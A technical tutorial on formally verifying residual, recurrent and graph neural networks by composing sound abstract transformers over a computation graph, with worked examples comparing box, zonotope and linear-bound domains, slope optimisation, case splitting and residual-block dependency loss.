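# Verifying residual, recurrent and graph neural networks by composing abstract transformers over a computation graph

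## Why sound rules for single operations give a sound analysis of the whole network

Neural network verification attempts to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic steps, with constants (the weights) set by training on examples. A classifier is a network that returns a score for each possible label and answers with the label that scores highest. Much verification work concerns local robustness, which requires the classifier to give the same answer throughout a region of slightly altered copies of a given input. This property attracts interest partly because it is comparatively easy to state formally. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that stating formally when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably no longer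 need the network.

Testing cannot establish robustness because the region of possible inputs is too large. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) take a small image of a handwritten 8 and let each of its 84 brightest pixels become brighter independently. If pixels are stored as 64-bit numbers, the region contains more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. Their program, also called AI2, proved in a single pass through a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) that the network labels every one of these images an 8.

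The analysis passes a set of images, described by a few numbers, through the network, and each operation has a rule for turning one set into the next. This method is abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot (1977) introduced in *Abstract interpretation* for analyzing computer programs. AI2 applied it to convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, a neuron being one of the values computed inside a network. AI2 had a forerunner in Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 work, which Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) cite in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* for interval analysis of networks.

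### The network as a computation graph

A computation graph is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are inputs or operations and whose edges say which values each operation reads. Each operation node v has a function f attached to it. If v reads from the nodes u₁, …, uⱼ, its value is

out(v) = f(out(u₁), …, out(uⱼ)),

and an input node simply has the value that the user supplies. Because there are no cycles, one can list the nodes so that each comes after everything it reads. This is a topological order, and computing the values in any such order gives the same result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a current verification program, uses nearly the same definition, with separate nodes for weights and other constants.

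In a feed-forward network, the nodes form layers, and all edges run from one layer to the next. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a non-linear function to each entry, most often the ReLU, max(0, x).

A residual network adds the input x of a block of layers g to the block's output, giving x + g(x). In the computation graph, this addition is a node with two incoming edges, one from the last operation of g and one directly from x.

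A recurrent network applies the same cell to each element of a sequence, with the cell's previous state as an extra input. Textbooks draw this with a loop, but the length of a given sequence is known before the run starts, so one can replace the loop with a copy of the cell for each element. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes the looped drawing as an infinite family of loop-free graphs, one for each length.

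Graph neural networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with its bonds. In each round of message passing, every node in the input graph combines its features with those of its neighbours. The computation graph has separate operation nodes for each round, which take values from the previous round, so a ring in the molecule does not create a cycle in the computation graph.

### Enclosing sets and the local soundness condition

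An abstract domain is a family of sets simple enough to store and compute with. The simplest is the family of boxes, which have a separate lower and upper bound for each value. A program stores only the bounds, which describe the box without listing its points. The concretisation γ(a) of a description a is the set of all points that a describes.

Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them has the description 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. Its concretisation is a full square, which contains the four original points, five more with whole-number coordinates, and infinitely many others. An enclosure may contain extra points as long as it contains all the original ones.

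Now take an operation f and write F(S) for the set of all results f(x) with x in S. An abstract transformer for f is a rule F♯ that takes a description of the possible inputs and returns a description of the outputs. (The name has nothing to do with the Transformer architecture.) The rule is sound if

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) for every description a in the domain.

Soundness means that applying the real operation to any point covered by the input description gives a point covered by the output description. Suppose f maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). On the square above, the box rule returns the range [−3, 3] for the first coordinate. The rule is sound, but this range is wider than that of the four original points, whose values run from −1 to 2.

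A rule must be sound for every description, because a rule that works for some can fail for others. When two intervals contain only positive numbers, we can multiply them by multiplying their lower ends and their upper ends. Albarghouthi tries this on [−1, 1] and [−3, −2] and gets [3, −2], whose lower end is above its upper end. The sound rule computes all four products of the ends and takes the smallest and the largest, which gives [−3, 3]. Testing the shorter rule only on positive intervals would not reveal the error.

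### The composition proof

Albarghouthi recounts that Turing used this general pattern of argument in 1949 to prove a factorial routine correct. Turing proved a lemma about each instruction and then combined the lemmas. For networks, the lemmas are the local soundness conditions.

Take two operations first, f followed by g, with sound rules F♯ and G♯. Let a describe the possible inputs.

1. Soundness of the first rule gives F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).
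2. Applying g to a larger set gives a larger set of results, so G(F(γ(a))) ⊆ G(γ(F♯(a))).
3. F♯(a) is itself a description in the domain, so the soundness of the second rule applies to it: G(γ(F♯(a))) ⊆ γ(G♯(F♯(a))).

If F♯ and G♯ are sound rules for f and g, then for every x in γ(a), g(f(x)) lies in the set described by G♯(F♯(a)). Applying one rule after the other is therefore a sound rule for the composed function. Gehr and colleagues prove such a theorem for all functions built from linear maps, case distinctions and composition, which covers ReLU and convolutional layers.

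In a general graph an operation may read values from much earlier, so "the output of the previous step" is not enough to go on. The remedy is to keep everything. Number the nodes v₁, …, vₘ in topological order with the n inputs first. For each input x in the region X, running the network produces a list of m values. Let Sₖ be the set of all lists of the first k values that occur as x ranges over X. The analysis produces descriptions aₙ, aₙ₊₁, …, aₘ, where aₖ describes a set of lists of length k. The claim is that

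Sₖ ⊆ γ(aₖ) for every k from n to m.

When k = n, the lists are the inputs, so Sₙ = X. The analysis starts with a description aₙ chosen so that X ⊆ γ(aₙ).

Suppose the claim holds for k − 1. The operation at vₖ reads some entries of the list, all of which are already present because of the ordering, and appends one new entry. Write Eₖ for this appending step, applied to a whole set of lists, and Eₖ♯ for its rule. Then

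Sₖ = Eₖ(Sₖ₋₁) ⊆ Eₖ(γ(aₖ₋₁)) ⊆ γ(Eₖ♯(aₖ₋₁)) = γ(aₖ).

The first inclusion holds by the induction hypothesis, and the second holds because the rule for vₖ is sound. After the last node, we discard the entries that are not outputs, and what remains contains every output the network can produce on X. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, proves soundness for a full graph by the same induction over the nodes.

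The induction hypothesis has to cover the whole list of values jointly if later rules rely on recorded connections between them. Showing node by node that each value lies in its own range is enough for boxes, but not for richer domains. Suppose an analysis has recorded that two values u and w are equal and that both lie in [−1, 1]. A rule that returns 0 for u − w is sound given that record. But if the induction had established only the two ranges, it would not exclude u = 1 and w = −1, whose difference is 2.

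The proof therefore requires each rule to be sound on all its inputs jointly, meaning for every combination of argument values that the description admits, whether or not any real input produces that combination. It also requires the graph to have no cycles, because computing the enclosure of a node on a cycle would require already having it, and the induction could not proceed. Programs with loops have the same difficulty, and Cousot and Cousot's paper includes methods for handling it, based on finding a set that another iteration of the loop does not enlarge.

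The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, its weights, how it was trained or how many operations read a given value. The operations need not be linear or even continuous, and the sets need not be convex. The analysis can switch to a different kind of set partway through the network, provided that the new set contains the old one. It can also combine two sound analyses by keeping only the points that both allow, because the intersection of two sound results is also sound, as Singh and colleagues note. The argument assumes correct rules and exact arithmetic on real numbers, so it does not cover mistakes in the rules or rounding errors in the computer.

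### Proved, refuted and unknown

To verify a property, the analysis compares the final enclosure with the set C of acceptable outputs. If the enclosure lies inside C, then by the composition result every real output does too, which proves the property. If part of the enclosure lies outside C, that alone does not show whether the property holds.

A small network from Bollig's notes shows why. It has two inputs and three ReLU units and computes

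y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

which is simply the larger of x₁ and x₂. Let both inputs range over [0, 1], so that y really ranges over [0, 1] as well. With boxes, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1] and the first term in [0, 1]. The second term lies in [0, 1] and the third is 0. The enclosure for y is [0, 2].

This enclosure proves neither y ≤ 1.5, which is true, nor y ≤ 0.9, which is false. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample to the second bound because it belongs to the region and gives y = 1. A counterexample must be a real input on which the network violates the property. A point of the enclosure outside C doesn't qualify, because there may be no input that produces it. Singh and colleagues therefore give verifiers a third verdict, "unknown". In program analysis, a warning about a violation that cannot occur is usually called a false alarm, and *Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot's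 overview of the field, attributes false alarms to incomplete abstractions.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Singh and colleagues report that the robustness question for feed-forward ReLU networks is decidable but NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case. For arbitrary architectures and properties, verification is undecidable.

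An option between these two is to cut the region into pieces and analyse each one, which is the idea behind branch-and-bound. In the example, we can cut the region at x₂ = 0.5. For x₂ in [0, 0.5], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5]. For x₂ in [0.5, 1], the first lies in [0, 0.5] and the second in [0.5, 1]. Both halves give y ≤ 1.5, a bound that a single pass could not prove but two fast passes can. More cuts tighten the bound, since strips of width w give y ≤ 1 + w. However, no finite number of strips proves that y ≤ 1, which is also true, so boxes with cuts of the input are still not a complete method.

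### Why precision does not compose

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A rule that always returns the set of all real numbers is sound, but the enclosure it gives for a network's output can't be used to prove anything useful. A useful analysis also needs precision, meaning that its enclosures are not much larger than the sets of values that can occur, and the composition proof does not address this.

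The best rule for an operation returns the smallest enclosure the domain allows, but sometimes no such rule exists. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, observe that an operation generally has many sound rules, none of which is better than all the others. Even where best rules exist, chaining them may not give the best result for the chain, as *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) points out.

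In Albarghouthi's example, a network computes −x and adds it to x, so its output is always 0. If x lies in [0, 1], the box for −x is [−1, 0], and the sum of the two boxes is [−1, 1]. The rules for negation and addition are each the most precise that boxes permit, but composing them does not give the best box for the whole function, which is the single point 0.

The analysis loses precision when the box has to hold x and −x together. After the negation, the list of values from the proof is (x, −x), and the possible lists form a line segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The smallest box around that segment is a square, which includes (1, 0), a pair that no input produces. The addition introduces no further error, because [−1, 1] is exactly the set of sums of points in the square. If no later operation read x, the box would only need to hold −x, and [−1, 0] is exactly the range of −x.

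This error is called lost dependency because the analysis treats two quantities computed from the same source as if they could vary independently. It also explains the 2 in the previous example, which requires x₂ = 0 in the term ReLU(x₁ − x₂) but x₂ = 1 in the term ReLU(x₂). As that example shows, the error can occur in an ordinary feed-forward network. Any value used by more than one operation can cause it, and in a fully connected layer, many units use each value from the previous layer.

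Exactness does compose. If every rule returns precisely the set of possible results for every description it may receive, the inclusions in the proof become equalities, and the final enclosure is exact apart from any slack in the description of the input region. But each rule must be exact for the whole list, including the old values, and the negation above shows that a rule can be exact for the new value without being exact for the whole list.

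One way to lose less precision is to use a domain that can record the connection between x and −x, though this requires storing more numbers for each value. Another is to use a single rule for several operations together. *Transfer Function Synthesis without Quantifier Elimination* (2012) gives an example from program analysis, using a domain that can record equalities such as x = 1 or x = y but not equalities with an offset. The program sets x to y − 1 and then subtracts this new x from y, which always leaves y equal to 1. The domain cannot record that x is one less than y after the first step, so chaining the rules for the two steps cannot establish the final value of y, but a single rule for the whole block can. There are infinitely many possible blocks, so people cannot write a rule for each by hand, and the paper instead uses a program to derive the rules.

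*Analyzing the Analyzers* describes one technique for deriving such rules, symbolic abstraction, which expresses what the operations do as a logical formula and looks for the tightest description in the domain that follows from that formula. In *The Best of Abstract Interpretations*, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2025) study when chaining the rules, without changing them, gives the best result. They find this hard to achieve in general, and offer a logic for proving it for a particular program and input description.

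## A small feed-forward network worked through in three domains

The network in this section has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which range independently over [−1, 1]. It computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, p = ReLU(a), q = ReLU(b), y = p + q.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, begin their running example with these operations. The network is small enough that we can find the exact range of y by hand and hold every analysis against it. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

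y = x₁ + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

The maximum is between −x₁ and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. The input (0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 0) gives 2, so the exact range is [0, 2].

This network uses only two kinds of operation, ReLU and affine. An affine operation multiplies its inputs by constants, adds up the results and adds a further constant. Each domain needs one rule for ReLU and one for affine operations.

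### Boxes

For an affine layer z = Wx + c whose inputs lie between the vectors l and u, let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to 0. The box rule, which Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write in this form, is

W⁺l + W⁻u + c ≤ z ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + c.

A term is smallest at its input's lower bound if its weight is positive and at the upper bound if its weight is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

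On the small network the rules give:

1. a lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2], and b lies in [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
2. p lies in [0, 2], and so does q.
3. y lies in [0, 2] + [0, 2] = [0, 4].

The upper bound is twice the true maximum because step 1 loses the dependency between a and b. Step 1 gives the exact range of each variable, but the pair always satisfies |a| + |b| ≤ 2, which describes a diamond, while the box is the whole square around it. The later steps, including ReLU, add no error. ReLU maps the box exactly onto the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], and the coordinate sums of points in that square fill [0, 4]. Reaching y = 4 would require a = 2 and b = 2 together, but a = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and b = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

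### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over [−1, 1]. The domain records dependence between values by letting them share symbols. A value c + g₁ε₁ + … + gₖεₖ has the range c ± (|g₁| + … + |gₖ|).

The affine rule applies the layer's own formula to the centres and to the coefficients of each symbol. It is exact because an affine function of affine expressions is an affine expression in the same symbols. For Albarghouthi's network that adds x to −x, boxes gave [−1, 1], but this rule gives exactly 0 because the coefficients of x and −x cancel.

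ReLU has three cases. If the input's lower bound l is at least 0, the output is the input, and if its upper bound u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both are exact. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable ReLU, which no single linear function describes. The rule encloses it in a band between two parallel lines:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λ(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph bends downwards between them. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, so it stays below the graph on both sides. The vertical gap between the lines is −λl. Writing μ for half of it, we can describe the band as

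ReLU(x) = λx + μ + με_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where ε_new is a fresh noise symbol that stands for the position inside the band.

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced this rule with a verifier called DeepZ. AI2 had already used zonotopes, but with a general-purpose ReLU rule that was slower and less precise. Other slopes λ between 0 and 1 also give sound bands, but DeepZ uses u/(u − l) because it minimizes the band's area. Below that slope the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows, and above it the area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ. Minimizing area is a rule of thumb, and no zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU is best for every purpose, since the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope.

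For the small network, set x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂.

1. a = ε₁ + ε₂ and b = ε₁ − ε₂, each with range [−2, 2].
2. Both ReLUs are unstable, with λ = 2/4 = ½ and μ = 4/8 = ½. So p = ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₃ and q = ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₄.
3. y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, with range 1 ± 2 = [−1, 3].

The two ε₂ terms cancel, which lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3. The zonotope's lower bound is looser than the box's, because the band around an unstable ReLU includes negative values, which ReLU never outputs. Neither interval contains the other, but both are sound, so we can intersect them to get [0, 3].

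The affine steps were exact, so the excess comes from the relaxation, the simple enclosure that replaces the ReLU. Solving the formula for p in step 2 for ε₃ gives ε₃ = |a| − 1, and likewise ε₄ = |b| − 1. The fresh symbols are therefore functions of x₁ and x₂, but the zonotope treats them as free. Its upper bound of 3 requires ε₃ = ε₄ = 1, hence |a| = |b| = 2, which the diamond excludes. Its lower bound of −1 requires ε₁ = −1 and a = b = 0, but a = b = 0 forces x₁ to be 0. The relaxation again loses a dependency, this time between each ReLU's error and the inputs that determine it.

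Each unstable unit adds one symbol, and the running time grows with the number of symbols. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still adds symbols this way. In experiments on images of handwritten digits in which every pixel could change by 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties of a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden units, taking an average of 133 seconds per property. The network's training had included an abstract analysis, which makes proofs much easier to find.

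### Linear bounds and back-substitution

For each value, the third domain stores a numerical range and two linear functions of earlier values, one bounding the value from below and the other from above. Two papers published within months of each other introduced this domain. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) called it CROWN, and the 2019 paper from which our network comes called it DeepPoly.

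For an affine operation, the operation's own formula serves as both bounds, so nothing is lost. A stable ReLU is exact as before. For an unstable one the rule is

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for some α between 0 and 1.

The tightest linear upper bound is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), because any linear upper bound must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, and so lies on or above the chord everywhere in between. The lower bound can be any line αx with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. Slope 0 is exact for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones.

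In the small network both chords have slope ½, so p ≤ ½a + 1 and q ≤ ½b + 1. With α = 0 the lower bounds are p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0. Back-substitution now replaces each value in a bound by its own bound, step by step towards the input:

y = p + q
≤ (½a + 1) + (½b + 1) = ½a + ½b + 2
= ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0, so the result is [0, 3]. The upper bound depends on the line in which we substitute numeric ranges. Substituting the ranges of p and q in the first line gives 2 + 2 = 4, and substituting the ranges of a and b in the second gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The x₂ terms cancel only in the third line, where everything is in terms of the inputs.

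A negative coefficient swaps the roles of the two bounds, so an upper bound on p − q uses the upper function of p and the lower function of q, which gives p − q ≤ ½a + 1. CROWN's main theorem generalises this sign rule to networks of any depth. The last step is to maximise the resulting linear function of the inputs. If each input may move by at most ε from a centre, the maximum is the function's value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here that is 2 + 1 · (1 + 0) = 3.

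The box's upper bound on y is 2 too high because the box does not track that a and b depend on the same inputs. Linear bounds do track this, but the chords still make their upper bound 1 too high. The formula for y at the start of this section gives y ≤ x₁ + 1, while back-substitution gives y ≤ x₁ + 2. At the input (1, 0), a and b both equal 1, so each ReLU returns 1, but each chord allows 1.5.

The better lower bound comes from choosing α = 0. With the same slope α in both units we get y ≥ αa + αb = 2αx₁, whose minimum is −2α. Slope ½ therefore gives −1, the same as the zonotope, because a lower line parallel to the chord gives exactly the zonotope's band. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, also used parallel lines, and it reached the same precision as DeepZ in the DeepZ experiments. CROWN allows the two slopes to differ, which Zhang and colleagues credit for certified robustness radii up to 26%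 larger than Fast-Lin's. DeepPoly chooses the slope that encloses the smaller area, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. In our network the two areas are equal.

One could also keep both lower lines, which form a triangle with the chord. This triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU. In the small network, substituting both lines for both units produces four lower bounds on y, namely 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, and the largest of the four equals y at every input. But a sum of k unstable units would produce 2ᵏ lower bounds, which is why the DeepPoly paper allows only one lower line per unit. Albarghouthi's polyhedron domain keeps the triangle and avoids listing the combinations by solving a linear program for each bound, which takes more computation. The triangle would not improve the upper bound here, because its top edge is the same chord.

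### Comparing two scores

The scores that a classifier compares usually depend on the same hidden units. The full DeepPoly example adds a second hidden layer to our network, with units ReLU(y) and r = ReLU(p − q), and two outputs, ReLU(y) + r + 1 and r. Back-substitution gives the outputs the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These overlap, so they do not show that the first output is always larger. We can instead treat the difference of the outputs as one more affine operation and bound it. Then r cancels, leaving ReLU(y) + 1, whose range [1, 4] is positive, so the first output is always larger.

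Another example, from the 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues, shows how much this step matters. Boxes fail to prove that one score exceeds the other, while zonotopes give a lower bound of 0.11 on the difference and linear bounds give 0.2. Boxes fail only because the final step compares the ranges of the two scores. In terms of the two hidden units, p and q, the difference is 1.5 − p + 2q, with p in [0.1, 1.3] and q in [0, 0.5]. Applying the box rule to this formula also gives a lower bound of 0.2.

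### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are smooth S-shaped curves. Both rise everywhere, bending upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Neither has a straight section, so the relaxation loses precision whenever the input range is more than a single point.

If the whole range is positive, the curve lies above its chord and below each of its tangents, so the chord serves as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper bound. If the whole range is negative, a tangent serves as the lower bound and the chord as the upper bound. A range with 0 inside it is harder to handle.

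DeepZ handles every range with one construction. Let f be the curve and s the smaller of its slopes at l and u. The slope of an S-shaped curve first rises and then falls, so within the range it is never below s. Starting from the left end, the curve therefore climbs at least as fast as a line of slope s, and going back from the right end it drops at least as fast. This gives

f(l) + s(x − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) + s(x − u),

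two parallel lines, which a zonotope can represent with one fresh symbol, just as for ReLU. DeepPoly uses the same lines but replaces one of them by the chord when the range lies on one side of 0.

CROWN's upper bound for a mixed range is the line through the left end of the curve that is tangent to the curve at a point d further right. The program finds d by solving (f(d) − f(l))/(d − l) = f′(d). If d would lie beyond u, CROWN uses the chord instead. For tanh on [−2, 2], DeepZ's upper line is at 0.82 at x = 0, where tanh is 0, while CROWN's is at 0.20. At x = 2, where tanh is 0.96, DeepZ's line is exact and CROWN's is at 1.36. DeepZ's band has the smallest area only among bands that stay between f(l) and f(u), and on wide ranges that restriction adds a lot of area.

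### Why the inner ranges come first, and what they cost

Every relaxation above contains l and u, the range of the unit's input. For a and b these were easy to find, as both are affine functions of the network's inputs. For r = ReLU(p − q) in the second layer, we need the range of p − q before we can draw a chord, and that range depends on the chords for p and q. Back-substitution gives

p − q ≤ ½a + 1 = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 ≤ 2,
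p − q ≥ −½b − 1 = −½x₁ + ½x₂ − 1 ≥ −2,

and only now do we know that r ≤ ½(p − q) + 1. A verifier thus works through the network layer by layer, and for every unit it runs a separate back-substitution all the way to the input.

A range that is too wide makes later steps of the analysis less precise. Linear bounds show that y ≥ 0, so ReLU(y) is stable and the analysis handles it exactly. The zonotope's range for y was [−1, 3]. With that range alone, the analysis treats the same ReLU as unstable and adds a symbol and an approximation error, even though the ReLU never changes y.

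Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, derive the cost by writing back-substitution as matrix multiplication. Take n affine layers with N units each. The bounds for all N units of layer k form an N × N matrix of coefficients, and moving them back across one affine layer multiplies this matrix by another of the same size, which takes about N³ operations. Crossing a ReLU layer only rescales the coefficients, at a cost of N². Layer k has about k affine layers to cross, so it costs kN³, and the sum over all layers is

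N³(1 + 2 + … + n) = N³ · n(n + 1)/2,

which is of order n²N³. Running the network once, or pushing a box through it, takes of order nN² operations. For ten layers of 1,000 units that is 10⁷ operations, against roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ for full back-substitution. Most of the expense comes from the inner ranges. If they are already known, a single output needs one backward pass, which costs about as much as computing a gradient. In convolutional layers each unit reads only a small patch of the layer before, and an implementation that skips the zero coefficients saves much of the work.

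Zonotopes need only one forward pass, but the number of operations can grow just as fast. If every unit is unstable, about kN symbols have accumulated by layer k, and updating all their coefficients in an affine layer takes about N² · kN operations. Summed over the layers, this is of order n²N³. The total is far lower when few units are unstable.

To save time, a verifier can stop the substitution after a few layers and insert the ranges it has there, or do full substitution only for selected units. Both approaches miss cancellations further back, such as the one that removed x₂ above.

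### Optimising slopes

Any lower slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a program can search for slopes that suit the property being verified and stop at any time with a valid bound.

In the small network, slope 0 was best for proving y ≥ 0. Suppose that we want to prove y ≥ x₁ instead, which is true because y − x₁ = max(|x₁|, |x₂|). With slope α in both units, the lower bound is

y − x₁ ≥ 2αx₁ − x₁ = (2α − 1)x₁ ≥ −|2α − 1|.

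Every combination of slopes 0 and 1 in the two units gives −1. A slope of ½ gives 0, which proves the property. DeepPoly's area rule uses only slopes 0 and 1, so it cannot produce this proof.

α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all units at once by gradient descent on a graphics processor. Each round of adjustment requires another pass of bound computation. Slopes cannot repair everything: the bound y ≤ 3 uses only the chords, which are already as low as straight lines can be. To get below 3, an analysis has to relax p and q jointly, which the monograph describes as a multi-neuron construction, or split the problem into cases.

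### Splitting into cases

Splitting the input region, as the previous section did with boxes, also tightens linear bounds, because narrower ranges bring the chords closer to the curve. If we split the region at x₁ = 0, the half with x₁ ≥ 0 has a and b in [−1, 2], and the chords give y ≤ ⅔(2x₁ + 2) ≤ 8/3. In the other half, they give y ≤ 4/3.

The choice of which input to cut also matters. One heuristic in α,β-CROWN, the current verifier that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes, multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the input with the largest product. Our bound was x₁ + 2, so the heuristic selects x₁. Cutting x₂ at 0 would also lower the overall bound to 8/3, but both halves would have that bound and need further cuts.

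For ReLU networks one can instead split on the sign of a unit's input, which makes that unit stable in each case. The small network needs three cases:

- If a ≤ 0, then p = 0 and y = q ≤ ½b + 1 ≤ 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, then q = 0 and y = a ≤ 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

This proves y ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

A case's own condition can also tighten its bounds. In the last case, y = 2x₁ could fall to −2 if x₁ ranged over all of [−1, 1], but a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 rule that out. To use such conditions without a linear program, a verifier can subtract non-negative multiples of them. Since a and b are not negative in this case,

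y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁a − β₂b for all β₁, β₂ ≥ 0,

and β₁ = β₂ = 1 turns the right-hand side into 0. The program can optimise these multipliers by gradient descent along with the slopes, and they are the β in the name α,β-CROWN.

Once every unstable ReLU is split, the network is affine in each case, so splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks. However, m unstable units can produce up to 2ᵐ cases, so verifiers rank the units by how much a split is likely to help and leave splitting until last. In control problems, α,β-CROWN typically begins with a gradient-based search for a counterexample and then tries a single pass of linear bounds. It starts splitting only if both fail, and processes tens of thousands of subregions in parallel on a graphics processor until it proves or disproves the property or runs out of time.

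## A residual block: one value used along two paths

A residual block computes y = x + f(x), where f is a short sequence of layers. The skip connection is the edge that carries x past those layers to the addition. Both the first layer of f and the final addition therefore take x as input.

The addition is affine, and all three domains handle it exactly. The bounds on the sum can still be far too wide, because both inputs come from x. This is another case of lost dependency. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) calls it the dependency problem.

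In image classifiers, f typically consists of a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution, and another ReLU follows the addition. ResNet2b, a small network that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists layer by layer, has two such blocks. The first turns 16 × 16 positions with 8 channels into 8 × 8 positions with 16 channels. Since x and f(x) then have different shapes and can't be added, the skip connection applies a projection, an affine map that changes the shape of x. Where the shapes already match, the skip connection passes x on unchanged.

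### The block x − ReLU(x)

Suppose a residual block takes a single value x in [−1, 1] and outputs y = x + f(x), where f(x) = −ReLU(x). Then y = x − ReLU(x), which equals x for negative x and 0 otherwise, so the exact range of y is [−1, 0].

With boxes, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], which is exact, and the subtraction gives

y ∈ [−1 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−2, 1].

This is three times as wide as the true range. The value −2 would need x = −1 on the skip connection and x = 1 inside the branch.

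With zonotopes, x = ε₁. The ReLU is unstable, with λ = ½ and μ = ¼, so ReLU(x) = ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂ and

y = ½ε₁ − ¼ − ¼ε₂,

whose range is −¼ ± ¾ = [−1, 0.5]. Half of the ε₁ term cancels. The rest of the excess comes from ε₂, which the zonotope treats as free although x determines it.

With linear bounds, αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½ for any α between 0 and 1. Because ReLU(x) enters with a minus sign, the upper bound on y uses the lower line and the lower bound uses the chord:

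y ≤ x − αx = (1 − α)x ≤ 1 − α,
y ≥ x − (½x + ½) = ½x − ½ ≥ −1.

A slope of 0 gives [−1, 1], while a slope of 1 gives the exact range, [−1, 0]. The two slopes tie under DeepPoly's area rule, which then defaults to 0, the worst choice for this block.

Changing the sign of the branch reverses the ranking. For x + ReLU(x), both terms grow with x, so their extremes occur at the same input and boxes lose nothing:

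| Domain | x − ReLU(x) | x + ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | [−1, 0] | [−1, 2] |
| Boxes | [−2, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 0.5] | [−1.5, 2] |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | [−1, 0] | [−2, 2] |

The addition rule is exact in every row, so the differences come from the domain and the ReLU's lower slope. No fixed slope suits both columns, which is another reason to optimise slopes for each bound.

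Even boxes are exact on this block if we rewrite it to use x only once. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the block computes −ReLU(−x), and applying the box rules to that formula gives [−1, 0].

Splitting the input also helps, but it helps boxes less. If we split at x = 0, the ReLU is stable in each half, and zonotopes and linear bounds become exact. With boxes, we still subtract [0, 1] from [0, 1] in the right half and get [−1, 1].

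A typical block then applies a ReLU to y. This ReLU always returns 0 because y is never positive, but the analysis can prove that only from the range [−1, 0]. With a wider range, it adds a further relaxation error, which enters both paths of the next block.

### Adding two zonotopes

Suppose that the values at the head of a block use the noise symbols ε₁, …, εₖ. Each ReLU inside the block may add a fresh symbol. Write η for the symbols created on one path and ζ for those created on the other. When the paths meet, they deliver

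a₀ + Σ aᵢεᵢ + Σ pⱼηⱼ and b₀ + Σ bᵢεᵢ + Σ qⱼζⱼ.

The sum is

(a₀ + b₀) + Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ)εᵢ + Σ pⱼηⱼ + Σ qⱼζⱼ.

Adding the two paths sums the signed coefficients of their shared symbols and leaves each path's fresh symbols unchanged. A plain skip connection creates no fresh symbols.

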